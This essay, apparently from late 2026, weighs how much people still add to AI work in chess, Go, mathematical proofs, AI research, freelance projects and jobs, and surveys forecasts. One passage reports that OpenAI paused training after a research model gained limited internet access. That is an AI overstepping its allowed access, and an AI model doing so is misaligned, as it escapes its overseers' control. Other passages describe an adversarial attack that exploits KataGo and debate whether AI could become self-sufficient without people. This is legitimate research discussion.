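| 26th | 2010–2015 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |

The draw rate fell to 87.5 per cent in the 32nd final, which ended in 2022, but one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. In the 33rd, 126 of the 136 games were draws, and the other ten were wins awarded because a former champion had died. The ten players who received those wins shared the title, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). By August 2026, 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws, according to Tani's 2026 report.

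Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, dates the change to the arrival of engines that use neural networks to judge positions. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) gives examples of earlier wins based on opening moves that engines had undervalued. In a 2017 game, his new move seemed at first to lose a piece, and its strength became clear only several moves later. By 2023 he thought people's main remaining hope was to build up small advantages by manoeuvring for a very long time behind fixed pawns. He tried this in the final, and after 71 moves he believed he could force the next concession. But doing so would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw. He tried something else, and that game was still drawn. Edwards won the title with only two wins, one of them through his opponent's clerical error.

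Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98 per cent of games in many tournaments are drawn. These draws do not prove that people add nothing, because every entrant is a person with engines and no game compares such a pair with an engine alone. Chess also seems to be a draw when both sides play well, so once engines reach that level, no human partner can improve the result. The federation's server is now hosting a trial of a scoring system that gives more points to a player who draws with extra material, in order to bring back differences between players.

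The record is evidence against slow communication being the main reason people stopped being useful. A typical chess position offers 30 or 40 legal moves, so naming the best one takes about five bits, which a person can convey in half a second. In fast freestyle games, the time people took to work out what to recommend was a real handicap. But in correspondence chess they had days, and their advantage still almost disappeared. The better explanation is that the engines no longer needed human input.

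### Go after AlphaGo

The change was quicker in Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, first beat a professional player in October 2015, then beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a strong Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning, and compared it with the chance if the player had made the program's choice instead. After the programs arrived, players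 also tried new moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than earlier new moves.

Some of this improvement may be imitation, since a player who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well when a similar program rates the moves. Either way, the study measures only how much machines improved human play, so it is not evidence about whether people could improve a machine's play.

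*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a weakness discovered in 2022 in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The researchers trained a program to look for KataGo's mistakes, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring, rather than by playing good Go. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without any help from a computer during play.

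In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), some of the same researchers tested three defenses: training on examples of the trap, repeated training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

A machine can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that an amateur would see. A person watching KataGo could have saved it the game by warning it about the ring of stones. But it took another program to find the weakness, and a program could also have given the warning.

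### How long partnership paid

Estimates of how long people could improve on chess engines depend on the start and end dates chosen. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 is the natural starting point, although engines did not clearly surpass all grandmasters until about 2005. The end is harder to date. At tournament speed, the last good evidence that people could improve on engines is from 2014, and an engine won in 2017. In correspondence chess, Edwards thought people could still do so until around 2021.

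Counting from 1997, people working with chess engines kept an advantage over engines alone for about 17 to 20 years at tournament speed and nearly 25 years in correspondence chess. Counting from 2005 would shorten both periods by eight years. If a person with an engine had to beat the best engine on the best hardware, the period might have ended before 2014. Even the longer estimates could be wrong by several years, because no tournament gave both sides identical engines and computers and added a person to only one side. The advantage was already small in 2014, at about one extra point in every ten or so games.

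These figures are a poor guide to how long people and machines will work as partners in other fields. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and an engine can play millions of games against itself, so developers can quickly tell whether a change has helped. A company can't run a merger a million times to find the best plan, which suggests that partnership will last longer in business and policy than it did in chess. But it may instead be shorter, because a general AI system can use what it learns in one field to improve in others, which a chess engine never could, and because AI is progressing much faster than it did in the 2000s. Work with quick, reliable tests, such as much of programming, should resemble chess more closely.

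Chess also has an upper limit on performance that most intellectual work lacks. Once every game is a draw, better advice cannot improve the result, but there is no obvious limit to how good a medicine or a theory could be. A useful suggestion would therefore help machines more in those fields than in chess, provided people could still come up with one.

### Pay without added strength

The strongest chess does not attract the most prize money. The International Correspondence Chess Federation, whose players may use engines, considered abolishing prize money in 2025. Lockwood (2025) estimated in *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress* that correspondence chess of this kind appeals to no more than a few thousand people worldwide. FIDE's *Blend of generations* announced a record minimum prize fund of €1,000,000 for the 2026 tournament that decides who may challenge the human world champion.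 Players in that tournament may not use engines, and an engine running on a phone could beat any of them.

Audiences want to see people compete, so a human player's mistakes do not make a game worthless. Buyers may likewise value some other kinds of work because a person did it. Correspondence players produce much better chess but attract few spectators and very little money. Many evidently still enjoy it, and entries to the preliminary round of their world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026.

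The survival of professional chess and Go offers limited reassurance about intellectual jobs in general, because people who hire an accountant or engineer usually want the right answer and have no reason to watch a person look for it.

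## Observation of AI in mathematics, AI research and paid work

A mathematician who wants a theorem proved, like a firm that hires an engineer, mainly wants the right answer. In 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The published accounts describe in some detail who did what, so it is easier to see what people still added in mathematics than in AI research or ordinary paid work.

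### Three results in mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given limit. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis is in effect the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit.

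In August 2026 Anthropic published a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. It had asked Claude, its AI model, to prove the hypothesis, and Claude failed but found something new about the share of zeros that behave as Riemann expected. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to several hundred other open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

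All three relied on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The table shows how people and machines divided the work.

| | Partial result, August | OpenAI's release, October | Riemann hypothesis, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Anthropic, though the result was a by-product | OpenAI, from existing open problems | Alpöge |
| Supplying ideas | Claude, extending earlier human work | The model, often using published methods | Alpöge and Claude, with Claude well ahead by the end |
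| Directing the work | Claude, with encouragement from staff | Mostly one prompt to one agent | Alpöge, over repeated attempts |
| Checking | Staff mathematicians and Lean | Lean, for 42 per cent of the problems at first | Lean, run by dozens of people |
| Explaining | A paper by Claude | Papers released with the results | People using AI, still unfinished |

Staff intervened least while the August work was in progress. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 subordinate copies of itself vet its approaches, while people did little more than tell it to "believe in itself" and "keep going". People contributed more once Claude had finished. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings, and Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined how the work related to earlier results. A third employee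 worked with Claude on the Lean version.

### What Alpöge added

Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. In a passage from the announcement, quoted by Borretti (2026) in *Re*, he writes that he had secretly planned to work on the problem decades later and so tried to learn every tool that might be relevant.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the announcement, which also describes who had which ideas. Alpöge had the pair working on "combining two quite different ideas present in a toy setting", meaning a simplified version of the problem. He then found the corresponding realistic situation. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe".

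Alpöge gives one example. Mathematicians long ago proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in which functions take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on counting the same root several times, which is easy to arrange for functions but has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The idea of imitating this repeated counting with a chain of operations called theta lifts came from the toy setting. For a sum over primes and their powers up to some number X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, which is 1,000 lifts if X is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of such moments.

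So a person chose the problem and the initial direction, and the machine contributed many of the most surprising steps. We can't tell from this how much Alpöge's involvement added, because nobody ran the same model for the same time without him. Claude worked almost alone in August and did not reach a proof, but more than the guidance may have changed before the successful attempt. Alpöge's timeline for the proof, which runs from 6 October to 16 November, begins with an OpenAI result, related to Stepanov's method, that did not exist in August. Anthropic may also have had a better model by then. A change in the guidance, the model or the published mathematics could explain the success.

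In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) is similarly unsure how much of Alpöge's record reflects skill in using AI and how much reflects better models and more compute. Persiflage first compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book in a library and takes it off the shelf. In a later footnote, Persiflage accepts a reader's criticism that this makes Alpöge sound too passive, and admits to not knowing how to judge the achievement.

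Some evidence suggests that such guidance was becoming less necessary. OpenAI's October release included two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the mathematician Tim Santens had considered "complete science fiction". *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly account of AI in mathematics, reports that almost all of the October results came from a simple prompt, in contrast to Alpöge's repeated, expert guidance. An expert may therefore have sped up the full proof by months, or by much less, without being essential to it.

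### Hundreds of problems at once

In *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Dent (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. People therefore did very little of the work at the time. But the results depended on a great deal of earlier work by mathematicians, who had formulated the problems and developed many of the methods.

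*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, a collection of comments on Proofs and Prompts, contains a good example of a model relying on mathematicians' earlier work without further help from them. Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another. Sauer found the trick and both papers in the model's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. Whether people will still add something depends on whether they keep having ideas that machines would not have had first.

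*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, or 9 per cent. Of these results, 63 per cent were complete solutions and 27 per cent solved special cases. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000 overall, far less than employing a mathematician for a year. At these prices, a person who contributed only solutions to such problems would find it hard to compete, even if they were occasionally faster.

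The release provides less evidence about the value of human guidance, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, argued in a 2026 lecture that evidence of this kind rarely comes from controlled conditions. Developers announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose the cost, and leave it unclear how much experts guided the work.

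Adamczewski and Bloom address Tao's criticisms in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, who works on problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 for their interest and difficulty, all still open in August 2026. Five AI systems then tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none.

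The benchmark cleanly measures what AI systems achieved alone, F(M, 0) in the earlier notation, but it has no group in which a mathematician helped. A larger budget would probably have raised the scores, and the laboratories had stronger unreleased models. The benchmark is still a useful corrective to the announcements because it also counts failures.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, takes a wider view by starting from the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. In the six months to early December 2026, AI systems and people working with them resolved 32 of the 100. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in a year. Nor were the machines succeeding mainly by finding a single exception to a general statement, which can be easier than proving one. Among the top 300 problems, such counterexamples made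 up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Ranking the problems by mentions makes it harder to exaggerate progress by counting easy ones. But the total includes results with heavy human guidance, like Alpöge's, as well as results that needed almost none. So although the total is strong evidence that machines have become very capable in mathematics, it is little help in estimating how much worse they would have done without people.

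### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. According to Quanta Magazine, he admitted presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The code compiled without errors on dozens of people's computers. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independently written programs confirmed that each step followed from the ones before.

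Machines did most of this work. Even Rubinstein, who ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The first step, making sure that the formal statement meant what mathematicians intended, most needed a person. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly wrote "some even number" in the formal version, Lean would accept the fact that 4 is 2 plus 2 as a proof.

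A person can make this contribution in very few lines. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes up only a few, although it relies on definitions elsewhere in the library. Once the statement is right, a machine can check a proof of any length against it. A mathematician reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through Alpöge's code, but nobody had to read it all to know that the proof was correct.

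But the amount of such work may be small too. People wrote and vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis once, before the proof existed, and anyone can now reuse it. Less famous problems need more of this work. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that 42 per cent of the released results had complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

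### Understanding and choosing

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told The New York Times that releasing a proof one did not fully understand was "frankly completely outrageous". Persiflage disagrees, saying it would make no sense to throw such a proof away, and thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Persiflage concludes that "the work on RH [the Riemann hypothesis] can begin" now that a machine can produce a proof before anyone understands it.

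Some of that work is already under way. Within two days of the certification, Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide to the argument, written with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide is incomplete and relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. It shows that people wanted an explanation and that an expert, working with AI, was helping to provide one.

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no immediate practical use for the October results. He has no doubt, however, that once mathematicians understood the new ideas in the results, they would find new uses for those ideas, some of them practical. He treats this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but adds that it fails for anyone happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. If machines can apply the ideas just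 as well, human understanding remains valuable to the person who has it but does not improve the applications.

The computer scientist Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that people have a role in mathematics that better machines could not take over. Every true theorem is equally true, so a theorem's importance depends on the value people give it. Proving hard theorems used to settle much of this, since a result that broke a famous barrier obviously mattered. Now that proofs are easy to produce, mathematicians have to decide openly which questions deserve attention. Braverman accepts that AI can help explore and evaluate the options, but holds that it cannot decide what matters to people, because people themselves set that standard, however capable machines become.

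This seems right about the decision itself, but it is less clear how much paid work the decision creates. Judging which of two theories is more interesting may take a few experts an afternoon, while proving the theorems in them used to take hundreds of people their whole careers. Braverman replies that a community can set the standard credibly only if many of its members are actively doing mathematics, and that a society run largely by machines needs many numerate people to stay in control of it. He also notes that the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians, so supporting them is cheap. These are reasons for a society to keep paying mathematicians, but they would not persuade a firm that wanted only the proofs, or a population of machines that did not care what people found interesting.

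### AI research

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers the possibility that AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle with other tasks, such as planning a wedding. But Williams notes that proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work of making AI models more capable. If so, AI research should be one of the next fields in which people have less to add.

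AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. The share of code that researchers write is a poor measure of what they contribute. Suppose agents write 99,000 of a project's 100,000 lines and researchers write the rest. If the researchers' lines fix faults that the agents would have found the next day, their work saves one day. If those lines define how the agents score every experiment, a mistake in them could make the other 99,000 worthless.

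A measure of results would be more informative, and OpenAI published one in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the record of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly, on average, a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. If the model gives the word or symbol that comes next in the text a probability of one in eight, its loss on that item is 3 bits, and at one in four it is 2 bits.

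METR, the evaluator that ran the programmer trials, calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add compute and data, would suggest a slowdown, because each further tenfold increase usually brings a smaller improvement.

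AI systems taking over much of the research could explain the acceleration, but so could the staff finding a few very good ideas, or AI making the staff faster without replacing them. OpenAI wrote in its post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics, which suggests that the company did not think this had already happened in pretraining.

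A computer can calculate pretraining loss, so agents can try many small changes and keep those that lower it, much as developers of chess engines do. But a laboratory can afford only a few full-scale training runs, and choosing badly wastes a lot of compute. A researcher who is slightly better than the agents at predicting which small-scale improvements will still help in a large model could therefore be worth a high salary. That advantage would disappear if agents became better at these predictions, and every completed run gives the agents more data to learn from.

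The staff also decide when to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. As in Landry's argument, the value of this work depends on its aim. The people who made these decisions held back progress if progress means only a lower loss, but they contributed a good deal if the aim is AI that people can control.

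### Freelance projects

In mathematics and AI research, AI systems can often check whether they have succeeded. Much paid work has no such test, so a client has to judge whether the product is good enough. Mazeika and colleagues designed the Remote Labor Index, described in an October 2025 paper of the same name, to measure how often AI agents can do such work from start to finish.

The index uses 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An agent gets the same written brief and files the freelancer got and produces a finished product. Human evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

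In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects at a professional standard. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In these projects, a client still had to decide what to order, write the brief and gather the files, and evaluators had to identify the successes. The index doesn't measure whether a freelancer could fix the agent's failures in an hour, or whether advice would have improved the agent's successes. It also leaves out work that depends on talking to the client as the project develops, which is common in design and consulting.

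A rising score does not translate directly into lost work. Suppose a client has 100 projects that would each cost $600 from a freelancer. The client tries the agent first on every project, paying $20 for each attempt and $50 for a person to check the result. The agent succeeds on 41.3 per cent of the projects, so the client hires freelancers for about 59. The total is about $42,200 instead of $60,000, and freelancers get 41 per cent fewer projects.

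But the average price of a project has fallen by 30 per cent, so clients may order more of them. If they order 170 projects for every 100 they ordered earlier, freelancers have as much work as before. Few markets would respond that strongly, though some might. The client also pays for checking, which is new human work. Someone who looked only at freelancers' employment could then conclude that the agents had made no difference, even though the agents were doing more than two fifths of the projects.

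### Employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, was the first large study to find an effect on jobs. The researchers used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare occupations in which AI could do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service, with occupations in which it could do few. After they adjusted for changes that affected whole firms, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed since generative AI came into wide use. They found no such relative decline among older workers in the same occupations.

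An October 2025 study by the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no visible disruption in the economy as a whole. It measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing by calculating the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, that share rose only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread.

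The two findings are compatible. If young workers in the most exposed occupations make up 2 per cent of the workforce, a 13 per cent fall among them removes about a quarter of 1 per cent of all jobs, which could easily go unnoticed in a measure of the whole economy. A firm can also hire fewer beginners long before it dismisses anyone, which would hurt people at the start of their careers first.

Both results come from a time when the best agents could complete one freelance project in forty, so they are weak evidence about the effect of late-2026 agents. More recent commentary is mixed. Noah Smith, who had argued that scarce compute could keep human work well paid, wrote in September 2026 that jobs had held up. The economist Jason Furman argued in November 2026 that AI could do most of the work of the staff at the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president and which he once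 chaired.

Furman's example is informative because the council's staff do almost purely intellectual work. They read research, analyse data and write briefings, and have little physical work to protect their jobs. But the example is one expert's judgement, not an experiment. Even if it is right, the council should not necessarily dismiss most of its staff. A chair with fewer routine briefings to commission might ask the staff to examine more proposals, or need people who can explain the analysis to a sceptical official and take responsibility for it afterwards.

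### Why success at tasks has not emptied offices

Employment can hold steady even as machines become capable, because people still do the tasks that remain. Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, and AI learns to do nine of them almost instantly and at almost no cost. In ten hours, a person can now finish ten jobs instead of one by doing only the last task in each. With machines doing the same nine tenths of the tasks, employment stays the same if customers want ten times as many of these jobs at the lower price, but falls by half if they want only five times as many.

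Then AI learns the last task too. An hour of a person's work, which used to complete a whole job, now saves only the compute that AI would have used for that task. In this example, employment could stay steady while AI went from doing none of the work to doing nine tenths of it, then collapse when AI took over the rest. The model by Imas and colleagues also has sudden job losses that are hard to foresee from employment levels, though the cause is different.

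Organisations also change slowly. A firm may have contracts that last for years, customers who expect to speak to a person, and managers who don't yet know which work AI does reliably. These delays keep people in jobs that AI could already do more cheaply. Employment figures therefore don't show how many workers are still needed and how many AI could already replace.

Steady employment so far is therefore weak evidence that people will keep contributing over the long run. The number of horses in the United States was still rising decades after engineers built the first cars. The proofs and freelance projects show that AI can do far more than it could a year earlier, but they do not settle the matter either, because hardly anyone has measured whether a person could have improved the results, and at what cost.

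## Forecasts, and reasoning about centuries and a thousand years

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can't show what people will add decades from now, so researchers have surveyed experts about what they expect. Researchers usually ask when machines will be able to do people's work, but hardly ever whether people could still improve on the machines' work after that, which is the harder part of the claim.

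### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, before AI agents were much use. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, first published in 2024, collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. The combined forecast from 1,714 answers was a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50 per cent date was 2116, based on 774 answers.

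Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years in all three rounds of the survey and can't explain it. Before the question about occupations, respondents answered several about particular jobs, including one where they had to name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates.

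The forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. Respondents who were asked for the year by which there was a 50 per cent chance of machines doing all tasks gave a combined answer of 17 years away. Those who were asked for the probability by particular years put the same milestone 34 years away, so the dates are rough guides at best.

Some of the forecasts have already proved too cautious. Respondents did not expect six of the 39 tasks to become feasible within ten years, including solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. But OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, with some direction from researchers, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers sometimes err in the other direction. Of the 18 tasks that had also appeared in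 the 2016 round, 15 were given later dates in 2023.

Both main questions asked respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, so they left out the work people are most likely to keep doing. They also required machines to be cheaper than human workers, but if wages fell far enough, people could again be the cheaper choice for some tasks, as in the argument from comparative advantage.

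### More recent forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as an AI system on sale that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. Under this definition, the system could cost up to five times as much as a person.

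The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it did arrive, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by the 80 per cent figure gives an overall chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave similar answers.

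A system could meet this definition and still leave plenty of work for people. It might do a tenth of the tasks poorly, and few firms would replace an accountant with a system that cost five times as much.

The median year has moved surprisingly little. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a 2011 poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which the median date for human-level machine intelligence was also 2050. The definitions differ, but it is hard to believe that experts learned nothing about the date from the events of the following 15 years. Some respondents may simply be naming a round year that feels far enough away.

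People who work closely with advanced AI tend to expect faster change. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading laboratories. The laboratory researchers' access to unreleased models is a reason to take their views seriously, but they also chose to work at companies that are trying to bring about such growth.

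The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has recently moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. This evidence is suggestive but imprecise, because METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times.

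In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) was more cautious. He thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but might take until the mid-2030s. Progress in programming might not carry over to work where success is hard to check, such as running a small business. Automating the research might also achieve less than expected if experiments still had to wait for scarce compute.

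### Why economists expect people to keep working

Economists expect much less disruption, even if AI advances quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 economists as well as AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

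The economists also predicted that in that scenario 55 per cent of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050 (the median forecast), down from 62.6 per cent in 2025. They attributed only about half of the fall to AI. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* likewise expect modest changes, with total US employment falling by 4 per cent by 2035.

So the median economist expects most working-age people to have jobs or want them 20 years after machines become able to do nearly everything. The economists mentioned the slow spread of earlier technologies, work in which people remain a bottleneck, and the time it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. These are good reasons to expect a delay of years or decades, but they don't show that it would last for centuries. The figure also covers every kind of job, so intellectual work could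 shrink much more than work as a whole.

### Three thresholds for removing people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed three thresholds that are closer to the claim than most definitions of AGI. Cotra's essay defines them by what would happen to a field if all the people, or all the machines, stopped working. The table also gives each threshold in the notation from earlier, where M is machine resources and H is human work.

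| Threshold | What it means | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone produce something | F(M, 0) > 0 |
| Parity | Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people | F(M, 0) > F(0, H) |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would raise productivity | F(M, 0) > F(M, H), or people cost more than they add |

AI systems could replace people in intellectual work without loss only if they reached supremacy, meaning that machines alone did at least as well as people and machines together. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 discoveries a year with people and machines together, 60 with machines alone and 10 with people alone. The machines are well past parity with people, but without people the laboratory would make 40 fewer discoveries a year.

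Lifland and colleagues count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather have only them than the world's best human researchers working without AI. That threshold is roughly parity between the two groups. Even if AI reaches it in 2027, as they forecast, people might still add a lot to AI research after that.

Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and might reach parity about two years after that. Millions of AI researchers would then speed up progress so much that supremacy could follow within another year. This forecast assumes that more AI research will replace the last useful human contributions within that year. In chess, people could still contribute usefully for much more than a year after engines overtook them. But chess engines did not design their successors, so AI research may progress much faster.

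Cotra applies supremacy only to goals that an outsider could judge by looking at the physical world, such as generating energy or launching something into space. She suggests imagining an alien as the judge. An alien could tell whether a rocket reached orbit, but not whether a sister wrote a letter or a community had accepted a court's decision. Her forecast therefore leaves open whether people would still matter for goals that an alien couldn't judge.

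### Machines that could survive without people

Self-sufficient AI is a separate milestone and probably a later one. In an essay from January 2026, Cotra defines it as a population of AI systems, with all the infrastructure they run on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. It would have to repair its power stations, mine its own quartz, and make chips and robots. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. If everyone died in early 2036, she wrote, the machines could probably carry on "for centuries in our absence".

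The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the two in Asterisk magazine, he gives a median estimate of 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra thinks inadequate software is the main reason they are not very useful. If so, better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick up something fragile. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails every week may cost more to repair than it earns.

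Lee also points to how slowly working machines spread. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the same point about driverless taxis, arguing that getting something to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

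Much depends on whether the growth has already begun. If factories make 10,000 useful humanoids this year and double production every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. If production triples every year instead, they will reach 100 million in nine. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. The two therefore roughly agree on how long the expansion would take, and disagree more about whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of it.

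They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills that people have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of workers who knew how to deal with the faults of particular machines would be gone. AI systems would face the same problem. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on much of this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more general AI could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

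Cotra's reply seems strong for chip factories, where demand for AI is pushing companies to expand. It is weaker for the thousands of minor suppliers that nobody has much reason to automate. But tacit knowledge can be lost only if the people who have it disappear before machines learn it. In an ordinary economy, people and machines would work side by side for years, so the need for tacit knowledge is a much better argument against early AI self-sufficiency than for lasting human work.

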